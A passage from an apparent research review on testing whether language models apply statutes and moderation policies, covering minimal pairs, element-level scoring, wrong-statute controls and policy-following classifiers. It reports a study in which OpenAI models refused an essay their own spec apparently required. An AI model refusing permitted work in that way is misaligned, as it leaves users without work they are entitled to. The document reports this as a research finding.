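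Purushothama and colleagues' data also allow a test of Newsom's analogy to a survey. If a model's variation mirrored the variation among people, the model should be evenly split where people are split and nearly certain where they agree. More than 1,300 people had judged the same 138 disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. The researchers compared the share who said "covered" with the probability each model gave to that answer. GPT-4 with the plain question produced the best match, with its probabilities accounting for 60% of the variation in the human shares. But those probabilities were far more extreme than the human shares. On the fitted line, a rise from 0% to 100% in GPT-4's probability of "covered" corresponded to a rise of only 52 points in the share of people who gave that answer. Asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly would therefore often suggest a consensus that doesn't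 exist among people.

GPT-4 was sometimes confident in an answer that most people did not share. One policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. A sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

A stronger defence compares models with courts. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Martínez, based on past U.S. cases, in which GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues found a similar 83% in their own data, after using the human answers to choose the best cut-off, and consider one error in every six cases too many for a court.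 Both positions are reasonable, because Martínez asks whether the model improves on a judge's own guess about ordinary usage, while Purushothama and colleagues ask whether a judge could accept its answer without checking it.

Arbel and Hoffman's newest reply is the experiment with hidden contract clauses. They report that different models, prompted in various ways, kept giving the same answer. When they rewrote contract terms to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed to match. These results meet both halves of the two-sided requirement, which neither Newsom's questions nor the insurance experiment tested. But predicting a clause that the parties wrote differs from saying what "landscaping" means to the public, so the results support using models on contracts more than they support Newsom's proposal. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that parties name a model in the contract,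 before any dispute. That would stop either party from later picking a model that favours it, though each could still pick a favourable prompt unless the contract also fixed the prompt's wording.

Newer models may make the dispute over wording less important. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 fairly robust to changes of wording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. A judge who wants to know what ordinary speakers mean would therefore get more consistent answers from such a model, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

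## Can a model work through the elements of a statute?

A model can give the same verdict under every wording of a rule and still base it on the wrong element. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset of Indian court cases, gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly chose the section on rioting but supported it with a passage about a fight, which alone does not amount to rioting. The expert had marked a different passage, in which the accused led a group that assaulted and threatened hospital staff.

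A model can also be right that a post breaks a rule but cite the wrong provision, an error that can't be detected by checking only whether it found a violation. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, gave models eleven definitions of hate speech from Canadian law and platform policies. One post called women objects and said a man "can just buy another one". Law students thought it wilfully promoted hatred. GPT-4 also found a violation, but the provisions it listed included the crime of advocating genocide, which nothing in its explanation supported.

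Errors about elements are hardest to detect when the correct verdict is "no", because one missing element is enough for that verdict. Suppose a model judges each of the four elements of the toy threat rule correctly 90% of the time, makes its mistakes independently, and calls a post a threat only if it finds all four.

| Post | Correct verdict | All four elements judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
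| Meets all four elements | 66% | 66% |
| Lacks one element | 93% | 66% |
| Lacks all four elements | 99.99% | 66% |

The model is equally bad at judging elements in every row, but it would score nearly perfectly on a test made up mostly of posts that lack every element.

### Scoring each element

To find such errors, coders and the model each record an answer for every element as well as a verdict. The tester can then report precision and recall for each element, and the share of texts on which the model judged every element correctly. The tester should also count how often the model's verdict differs from the one its own answers imply. For example, a model that finds no identifiable target but still calls the post a threat has not combined its answers according to the rule.

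The test needs texts in which an element is nearly present. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to build them, using short answers to science questions. Each answer contained some of the ten claims on a checklist. The researchers replaced many of the missing claims with a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rejected only 0.1% of the claims that were present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. Its total scores still correlated with the correct totals at 0.92. If a model made the same kind of error with a criminal statute, it would tend to find offences where an element was missing, and this might not show in an overall score.

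### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ as little as possible. The verdict should change when the difference is legally decisive and stay the same when only the wording becomes more or less charged.

| First post | Second post | What changes | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Omar, I'm going to shoot you tomorrow." | "Omar, I'm going to shoot your wedding tomorrow." | The act is no longer an injury | Threat, not a threat |
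| "Dana, tomorrow I'll be at the back door, and you won't be walking home." | "Dana, tomorrow he'll be at the back door, and you won't be walking home." | The writer is no longer the one acting | Threat, not a threat |
| "Priya, I'm going to break your arm." | "I'm going to break somebody's arm." | The target is no longer identifiable | Threat, not a threat |
| "Priya, I'm going to break your arm." | "Priya, you'll need a cast on that arm when I'm done with you." | Wording only | Threat, threat |
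| "This exam is going to kill me." | "This exam is going to be hard for me." | Wording only | Not a threat, not a threat |

Testers should count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A word list that flags "shoot" gets one of the two posts to Omar right, which looks like 50% accuracy, but it gets the pair wrong. Random guessing gets a quarter of pairs right.

*HOLogicBench* (2026) includes two edited versions of each of its 250 legal and financial cases. One changes a fact that reverses the correct decision, and the other changes a fact that does not, while the rules stay the same. A model fails one of the two versions if it always repeats its first answer or changes its answer after any edit. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) edits real judgments, but changes only facts that should not affect the outcome. The *HOLogicBench* paper notes that such edits measure how a model responds to facts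 and do not directly identify its internal reasoning.

Writing good pairs takes care, because a small edit can change more than one element. For example, someone might read "he'll be at the back door" as a threat to send an accomplice. Lawyers should therefore label each text without seeing its partner.

### Section 130 of the German Criminal Code

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much law a model needs in its prompt to recognise incitement to hatred. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code covers only conduct "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". It forbids inciting hatred or calling for violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or a section of the population. It also forbids violating human dignity by insulting, maligning or defaming such a group.

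The test used 150 posts that people wrote to resemble real hate speech. Four models released in 2024 judged the posts under prompts that gave different amounts of legal detail, from the number of a legal provision to definitions and examples from case law. Some prompts asked instead whether the constitution's article on free speech covered the post. Each score below is the agreement between a model and the expert labels, measured by kappa and averaged over six phrasings of the prompt.

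| Law in the prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of the free-speech article | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Text of the free-speech article | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Number of section 130(1) | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Text of section 130(1) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Simplified text | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Text, with an instruction to check the group and the conduct | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
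| A separate question for each element | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Separate questions and definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Separate questions and examples | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Separate questions, definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The best score was 0.41, about half the 0.79 reported for experts. Two models reached it, both with prompts that gave only the number of a provision. Adding the law usually lowered agreement, although Llama 3.1 did far better with definitions and examples than with anything else. Scores for examples alone were low partly because the models often refused to answer when the prompt contained more hate speech.

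The scores for individual elements varied widely. When given definitions, Qwen 2 recognised calls for violence with a kappa of 0.68, and Command R+ with a kappa of 0.52. They did moderately well at identifying the target group, with a best kappa of 0.51. But neither model scored above 0.05 for incitement to hatred under any prompt, or above 0.06 for insulting or slandering a group, which are the less concrete forms of the offence. Laypeople in the earlier German study also found incitement harder to judge than calls for violence.

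The separate questions also left out an element, asking about the group and the conduct but not about the public peace. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, shows why that can matter with a post saying that "German potatoes", a slur for ethnic Germans, deserve to be wiped out. The post calls for violence against a national group, but von Cossel argues that it is not punishable under this provision because hostility to the majority population does not threaten the public peace in the required way. A model that answered both questions correctly would still reach the wrong verdict on that post.

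### Asking about the wrong statute

Ludwig and colleagues then asked two of the models about the same posts under sections unrelated to hatred, such as section 123 on trespass and section 324 on water pollution, and under two section numbers that don't exist. The table shows the models' agreement with the experts' labels for section 130.

| Section in the prompt | Command R+, number only | Qwen 2, number only | Command R+, with text | Qwen 2, with text |
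| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130, the right one | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 120 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 123 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 324 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 400, does not exist | 0.40 | 0.37 | – | – |
| 1000, does not exist | 0.41 | 0.36 | – | – |

(The paper gives two figures for Qwen 2 with the text of section 130, 0.29 here and 0.20 in the main results.)

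A model that checked the posts against the law on trespass would answer "no" every time, giving a kappa of zero. But when Command R+ was asked about trespass, its kappa with the experts' judgments on incitement was 0.52, higher than the 0.32 it reached when asked about incitement. It was apparently answering a broader question, such as whether the post looked criminal. Its agreement with the experts under the number-only prompt is therefore not evidence that it applied section 130.

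The gap between 0.32 and 0.52 doesn't show that the wrong section improves a model's judgement. Only about 20 of the posts were punishable, so a dozen or so changed verdicts could produce a gap that size. The number-only prompt also tests memory as much as reasoning. A lawyer who had forgotten the numbering might assume that a question about a hateful post referred to the hate-speech provision.

The prompts with the statutory text are a fairer test because the model doesn't have to rely on memory. As a control, some prompts included the text of an irrelevant section instead. Command R+ did well on this control, since its agreement fell almost to zero. Qwen 2 did badly, since its agreement with the section 130 labels was higher with the text on water pollution (0.34) than with the right text.

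Kappa is an awkward measure for this control because a model that randomly flagged half the posts as trespass would also score about zero. The share of posts flagged under each wrong section would be clearer, since it should be 0%.

Ludwig and colleagues also compared each model's answers about free speech with its answers about section 130. They counted two answers as contradictory if the model called a post both protected and punishable, or neither. Command R+ contradicted itself on 60% of posts when the prompts gave only numbers and on 34% when they gave the text. For Qwen 2, the figures were 27% and 38%.

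These rates probably overstate the inconsistency. A personal insult can fall outside the protection of free speech and be punishable under a different section, so "neither" can be a correct pair of answers. "Both" may be defensible too, because the German constitution lets general laws limit free speech. A lawyer could say that a post falls within the scope of the right but may still be punished under criminal law. Even so, the rates are too high to treat the two prompts as two wordings of the same question.

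### Newer tests on real law

The closest newer experiment to the wrong-statute control is in *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, October 2026), which kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal question. In one test, models read a confidentiality agreement and said whether it imposed a particular obligation, then answered the same question about an unrelated obligation. For 12 of the agreements the correct answers differed, so a model had to change its verdict to get both right. Each of six models changed its verdict on only six to eight of the 12, and even then both answers could still have been wrong.

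In a test on human-rights cases, changing the article from privacy to inhuman treatment altered 31% to 59% of verdicts. The same facts can have the same correct answer under both articles, so a model could be right without changing every verdict. Rewording the question without changing the article altered 14% to 23% of verdicts, which suggests that the models responded to the article as well as to the wording. All the models were open, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and each test used about 30 cases, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

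Von Cossel returned to section 130(1) with the larger German dataset and models up to GPT-5 mini. Without a fixed structure to follow, most models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, including some that merely mentioned it. Germany bans Holocaust denial in section 130(3), but the prompt covered only section 130(1). The models treated a question about one provision as a question about whether the post was illegal or offensive, which resembles the error Ludwig and colleagues found.

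Von Cossel also had the models answer a yes-or-no question for each element, and a program combined the answers according to the statute. On the 868 posts where two lay coders had agreed, GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.34 with one long prompt containing the same steps and legal background to 0.83 with this method, while its recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84. GPT-5 mini's precision rose from 0.29 to 0.73, but its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.14.

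The collapse shows why a tester needs scores for each element. One wrong "no" on a required element makes the model miss the offence. If a statute has three required elements and a model recognises each about half the time, its recall will be around 0.14. The published scores cover only final verdicts, so they do not show which elements GPT-5 mini rejected. Most of the labels come from laypeople, and the subset with expert labels contains only nine punishable posts. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company that sells the method.

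*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) also added law step by step, this time for the German offences of insult and defamation. Four open models judged 3,263 tweets. Their average macro-F1 was 0.53 with only the section numbers and titles, 0.57 with a description of the offences, 0.56 with six decision steps in one prompt, and 0.59 with a separate prompt for each step. Adding more law therefore helped somewhat, unlike in most of the 2024 results.

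The absolute scores were still modest. The best version of each model missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal posts. A simple program that copied the label of the most similar tweet scored 0.64, which only the strongest of the four models consistently beat. GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 with numbers and titles alone, but that is weak evidence of how well it applies a statute whose elements are in the prompt.

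Current models seem to have largely stopped inventing sections. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the 13 proprietary models rarely or never cited non-existent laws or sections. Noticing a non-existent section in the user's question is a different skill, because the model has to correct the user instead of recalling the law.

### Invented statutes

With real statutes, a model may already know the usual outcome from court decisions or textbooks in its training data. A tester can prevent this by inventing a statute, so the model has to work out the answer from the text in the prompt.

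This line of work grew out of SARA, a set of tax problems that *OpenExempt* (2026) calls the "seminal dataset" for testing statutory reasoning. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), SARA has 376 cases based on adapted sections of the U.S. tax code. Its makers translated every section and case into a programming language, so a computer can work out the correct answers without a panel of lawyers having to agree on them. In 2023, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that GPT-3 had an imperfect memory of the tax code behind SARA. They then wrote simple synthetic statutes that it could not have seen, and it did poorly even on straightforward questions about them.

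The toy threat rule has an invented counterpart with the same structure: "A post is a velm if it says the writer will repaint an identifiable building; posts that quote a velm in order to report it are excluded." The post "Tonight I'm painting the town hall green" is a velm. "Tonight I'm painting the town red" is not, and neither is a post that quotes the first one to warn the caretaker. None of these posts contains violent language, so a model cannot rely on it to classify them. If a model applies the velm rule correctly but not the threat rule, it probably has trouble ignoring violent words. A model that fails on both may have trouble applying the elements.

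Strong recent models have done much better with made-up terms, as in Lin's test with invented category names. But that test involved sorting short messages, which is easier than applying a statute with exceptions and cross-references.

Even a perfect score on invented statutes would leave much of legal work untested. Lawyers are supposed to read a real statute together with the court decisions that narrow or extend its words. An invented statute has no such decisions, so no court has ruled on what counts as repainting a building under the velm rule. Invented statutes therefore test whether a model can follow a written rule, while the German studies also test whether it knows how courts have interpreted the rule.

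### Reading past the wording

Recent models do better than older software on tasks where matching words is not enough. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, July 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and six purpose-built tools on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. One task was to find contradictions, such as a policy that says "we do not collect any personal information" and later says the company collects email addresses. To find that contradiction, a reader has to recognise that an email address is personal information.

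The older tool PolicyLint reported five contradictions, all in one company's policy, and the researchers judged all five to be false alarms. The language models found substantially more contradictions. The researchers had no complete list of contradictions, so they could check what each system reported but not what it missed. On another task, labelling statements about sharing data with third parties, the models had an average precision of 91% but a recall of 71% against older human labels.

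These results fit the view that newer models rely on more than wording, but they do not test it directly. A model could flag a contradiction because "do not collect" and "collect" often signal one, without working out what each statement covers. Minimal pairs, in which the meaning changes but the wording barely does, would test for this. For example, there is no contradiction if a policy says "we do not collect any financial information" and also says that the company collects email addresses, even though the wording is almost the same as in a contradictory policy.

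### Written reasons as evidence

Many models now explain their verdicts, often element by element. Researchers call an explanation plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what produced the verdict.

Suppose the word list flags "Omar, I'm going to shoot you tomorrow" because it contains "shoot". A lawyer who is told only the verdict then writes that the post names a person, announces a future act by the writer and describes a physical injury. All of this is correct, but the word list checked none of it and would also flag the post about Omar's wedding.

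A language model can write an explanation that fits its verdict without describing how it reached that verdict, because it has learned from many legal texts what a justification looks like. Asking for the explanation first does not guarantee that the verdict depends on it, since the model may already be more likely to give one verdict before it starts writing.

Sadhu and colleagues tried to find when a model settles on its verdict by estimating the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of each sentence. They never found that the verdict had settled before the model named the legal provision. But the prompt required models to name the provision, and they usually did so in their opening sentence, before the first measurement. The order is therefore little evidence of whether the provision influenced the verdict. Models named the provision in 67% to 100% of answers, often in cases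 where changing it did not change the verdict. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depends on the cited law.

Lawyers can at least check whether a model's stated reasons are good. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns Korean court judgments into lists of the issues each court decided. In one insurance case, a death counted as an accident only if its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. One model never broke the question into these three conditions. Another, OpenAI's o3, addressed the cause of death but wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked. The scoring distinguishes these errors because it measures whether an answer covers each issue separately from whether it decides the issue correctly.

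Seven licensed lawyers in two groups graded answers to 44 cases, and the groups' scores agreed at an alpha of 0.87. That is high for a legal task, although half the points depended on the final outcome, which is easier to check than the reasoning. The GPT and Gemini models that graded the same answers agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. In a closer comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash was too lenient, giving credit when an answer mentioned a similar but legally distinct concept. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

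The rubric measures how closely the model's reasons match the court's, which is useful if a lawyer plans to rely on the model's reasons. It cannot show that those reasons produced the model's verdict, and it may penalise a sound argument that the court did not discuss.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, started with the other property, faithfulness. They trained LEGAL-BERT, an older kind of classifier, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two programs to pick out the snippets of each case that mattered most to the prediction. Snippets count as faithful if the classifier is nearly as confident when given only them, and much less confident when given the rest of the case without them. On a scale where 1 is best, one program scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these two checks, compared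 with 0.25 and 0.45 for random snippets.

A legal expert then read the snippets for ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The higher-scoring program's snippets did neither in seven cases, and the other program's did neither in nine. Many snippets were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. Another expert's selections from the same cases were shorter overall but were enough to establish a violation far more often.

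The study shows that evidence can score well on faithfulness and still make no legal sense. If the classifier did rely on those snippets, it predicted outcomes without anything a lawyer would recognise as a reason. But only one expert judged the snippets, and the programs may have cut off the words that gave them meaning. The study also does not show that lawyers reject the explanations of current chat models, which write whole sentences.

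Explanations are more useful when a tester treats them as predictions. If a model says that the first post to Omar is a threat because "shoot you" announces an injury, it should reach a different verdict when the post says "shoot your wedding". If it still flags the post, its verdict did not depend on the injury. If the verdict changes, the explanation has passed one test, although the model might have learned only that posts about weddings are usually harmless. A second pair, such as "shoot you" and "shoot your passport photo", would help rule that out.

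## Can clearer rules or special training make a model follow them?

When a model keeps applying a rule wrongly, its operators can rewrite the rule or train the model differently. Rewriting the rule takes fewer resources and is the right fix if the rule was unclear.

### Using disagreement to find unclear clauses

To find unclear clauses, a drafter can have several models apply the same rule, or one model apply two wordings of it, and read the texts on which the verdicts differ. Suppose two models apply the toy threat rule to "I'll break the legs of whoever keeps parking in my space" and reach different verdicts. One treats a target as identifiable only if the post names someone, while the other treats this target as identifiable because the neighbours could work out who is meant. The drafter can add a sentence specifying whether the post must name the target. If the models still disagree,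 at least one of them is probably misreading the rule.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and measured how differently 12 models responded. Three models, including o3, then checked whether answers from five OpenAI models, also including o3, complied with the spec. All five failed the check on 9.7% of requests where their answers differed greatly, compared with 0.7% where their answers were alike. If a spec is clear, at least one of several very different answers should comply with it, so the team takes these shared failures as a sign of contradictions or gaps in the spec.

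The three models that checked the answers also interpreted the spec differently (Fleiss' kappa 0.42). One request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate. The spec's drafters could fix this by stating whether omissions count as inaccuracies. The disagreement also makes the 9.7% less certain, because that figure depends on a majority vote among these three models.

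Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are following the rule. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, though Zhang and colleagues read the spec as requiring them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A drafter who looked only at disagreements between models would have missed this apparent violation.

### Rewriting a rule until the verdicts agree

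The experiment in which models split over "humanity's benefit" was part of a larger attempt to make such rules clearer. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned Anthropic's principles into 56 rules and had five open models judge whether chatbot answers complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

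The team measured disagreement as entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of interpreters that give verdict v. With five models and two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

One remedy kept the rule unchanged but told the models how to interpret it, using twelve strategies adapted from the principles courts use to interpret statutes. One strategy treats anything a rule does not mention as outside its scope. For a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, every strategy reduced disagreement among the models, lowering average entropy from 0.59 to between 0.40 and 0.55. For a rule about preferring human control, entropy was 0.64 without guidance and ranged from 0.43 to 0.67 with it, so some strategies slightly increased disagreement.

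The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new versions, and the team looked for ones on which twelve simulated readers agreed. A single model simulated all the readers by following each of the twelve strategies in turn. The table shows three of the best revisions, tested on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original rule: the response must | Revised rule: the response must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
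| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked these revisions found no substantial change in meaning. But the first revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a ban on promoting it. A response that doesn't mention torture, such as a recipe for lemon cake, satisfies the ban but arguably fails the duty. The stricter checks used for Weng and colleagues' certified rewrites would probably have rejected this change.

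Interpreters will also agree about a rule that nearly every answer satisfies or breaks, so low entropy doesn't prove that a rule is clear either. Few ordinary conversations involve torture, so the first revision may have lowered entropy mainly by making nearly every answer comply. Anyone who uses this method should report how often answers complied before and after the revision. They should also test the revised rule on other models, because all twelve interpreters here were the same model.

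### Using codebooks written for people

Social scientists often already have a detailed codebook for human coders. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested whether such codebooks work as prompts with little rewriting. They used three codebooks from economics experiments in which players exchanged messages. One asks whether a message makes a promise, and the other two ask how many steps of strategic reasoning it shows. These are GPT-5.4's accuracy figures:

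| Task | One-line definitions | Full codebook | Full codebook with its examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promises | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Strategic reasoning, voting game | 47% | 81% | 84% |
| Strategic reasoning, coordination games | 50% | 81% | 82% |

The full definitions made a large difference for strategic reasoning, a technical concept that GPT-5.4 could not work out from a one-line description. Letting it reason for longer did not make up for the missing definitions, and in the voting game, reasoning with only a one-line definition lowered accuracy by 11.5 points.

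GPT-5.4 scored 82–88% agreement with humans, a range the paper mistakenly reports as holding "across the four models tested". Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, scored 68–83%. The test included only messages on which two human coders had agreed. Their agreement on promises was low (an alpha of 0.48), so the test left out many of the hard messages. Çelebi and Penczynski call their setting a best case because the codebooks were unusually detailed and the players' vocabulary was narrow.

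Their results on promises count against their suggestion that researchers can tell a prompt is detailed enough when changing its wording or layout makes little difference. Without examples, paraphrasing the codebook changed accuracy by less than one point, yet GPT-5.4 mislabelled 26% of messages. Adding the codebook's 21 examples cut the error rate to 12%, so the earlier prompt had lacked information the model could use, even though its accuracy was stable.

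### Instructions or examples on Bluesky

Platforms can guide a model with written instructions or with examples of past decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 4,000 posts that they had labelled themselves from the social network Bluesky. The instructions were about 3,000 words long and covered the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules and exceptions. The examples came from Bluesky's own moderation decisions.

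On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22 because it found only 12% of the violations. Only 2.7% of the posts broke the policy, so finding one more violation would have raised Gemini's F1 by about 0.02. The test therefore rules out a large advantage for either method over the other with Gemini, but not a moderate one.

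Gemma 4, an open model, found more violations when given examples than when given instructions (recall of 0.92 versus 0.67), but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31, and it processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly. Examples can also repeat past moderation mistakes. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated, the researchers judged about 16% to be safe, so some of the examples were probably wrong.

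Including the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, probably because a short label such as "rude" doesn't specify how much rudeness is too much.

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave the same label when they had the full policy. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. If Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Gemma labelled an obscene insult to Christ as intolerance, citing Christians as the target, while Qwen labelled it rude, citing the crude language.

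Two of the researchers reviewed these disputes and often couldn't agree on which model was right (kappa 0.27). On the rude-or-safe posts, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. This is good evidence that the policy is unclear about how the exceptions limit the definition. The citations are weaker evidence of why the models disagreed, since they may only justify verdicts the models had already reached.

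### How CoPE learns from contradictory policies

Clearer wording helps only if the model uses it, and Mishra and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more likely to keep applying old labels. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training a small model on policies that contradict one another. The same text appears several times in the training data, with opposite labels under different policies. For example, the post that threatens Omar with a slap would be labeled 1 (violation) under the strict version of the toy threat rule and 0 (no violation) under the lenient one.

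A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right, even if it has memorised which posts people usually find harmful.

This works only if each policy gives a clear answer for each text. The team therefore refined its policies with a procedure it calls Binocular Labeling, then used them to build the training set:

1. The team writes a policy with a definition, a list of what it covers, exceptions and borderline examples.
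2. Claude 3 Opus rewrites the policy in different words while trying to keep the same meaning, and the team lightly corrects the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
4. People review the texts that received different labels and choose the label that better fits the original policy.
5. The team revises the policy to remove the ambiguities this exposes, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.
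6. The team writes four stricter or looser versions of the policy and labels the texts under each. For some subjects, it also makes small changes, such as removing one protected group, which produces 15 to 25 policies in total.
7. The team fine-tunes Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to answer 1 or 0 when given a policy and a text.

The resulting model matched or beat GPT-4o on F1 in each of these tests. All the tests except Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, used the team's own labels.

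| Test set | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

CoPE scored lowest on harassment, though its lead was also largest there. GPT-4o found only 17% of the harassment but had no false positives, so it may have applied a narrower definition than the policies did. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether CoPE's score was lower because the labels were inconsistent or because the subject is difficult.

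### Does CoPE follow the policy?

CoPE's developers have a commercial interest in the answer, because the lead authors work at Zentropi, which sells moderation tools. Zentropi requires a commercial licence for *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, a later model that also handles images, but the original CoPE is openly available, so anyone can test it.

The team's labeling method is a more serious concern. The test used texts and policies that CoPE had not seen, but most of the labels came from the same procedure as the training labels. In that procedure, people mainly reviewed posts whose labels differed between two wordings of the same policy. Suppose SafetyKit labels 1,000 posts and flags 200 under each wording. An F1 of 0.9 between the two sets of labels then means that 40 posts have different labels, and nobody needs to review the other 960. If SafetyKit wrongly flags the police post under both wordings,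 because both mention broken legs, the mistake enters the reference labels. CoPE can learn the mistake in training and get credit for repeating it, while GPT-4o loses credit for a correct answer. CoPE's four-point lead on hate speech could therefore come from learning SafetyKit's labeling patterns rather than from applying policies better.

One passage in the paper describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement "among humans", but the procedure compares one tool's labels under two wordings. Meeting the threshold therefore shows that the tool's labels are similar under both wordings, but doesn't show whether two people would reach the same verdict.

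Ethos is a better check because outsiders labelled it, and CoPE only ties with GPT-4o on it. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which have fixed categories, scored 83% and 82% on Ethos. A model can evidently do well on it with a general idea of hate speech, so it is a weak test of whether CoPE follows an unusual definition.

Contradictory training may also let a model take a shortcut. It could learn to estimate how offensive a text is and how strict the policy sounds, then flag the text if it seems offensive enough for that policy. This would give the right label for the slap post under both policies in the toy example without checking any element. The small changes in step 6 make the shortcut less useful, but the team made them only for some subjects. A stronger test would use two equally strict policies that cover different things, such as one that protects religious groups but not nationalities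 and one that does the reverse. The model should get credit for a text only if it gives the right label under both.

Even if CoPE passed that test, the result would apply only to some kinds of rules. The team deliberately left out criteria that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. That choice excludes most rules on misinformation and many criminal offences, including threats as the U.S. Supreme Court defined them in *Counterman*. It also excludes rules that depend on facts outside the post, such as Meta's policy on veiled threats.

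Zentropi released a successor, *CoPE-B-A4B*, in May 2026, according to ROOST, a group that supports open safety tools. In the model card, Zentropi says the model has "substantially improved policy steerability" and room for much longer policies. Steerability is the right property to measure, and a paired test like the one above would show how much it has improved.

### Other models that take a policy as input

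CoPE outputs a single digit, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), these models follow the approach of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by giving it a policy and rewarding verdicts that matched human experts'.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how much the special training helped. In the internal test, a model judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right.

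| Model | All policies right (internal test) | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the special training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
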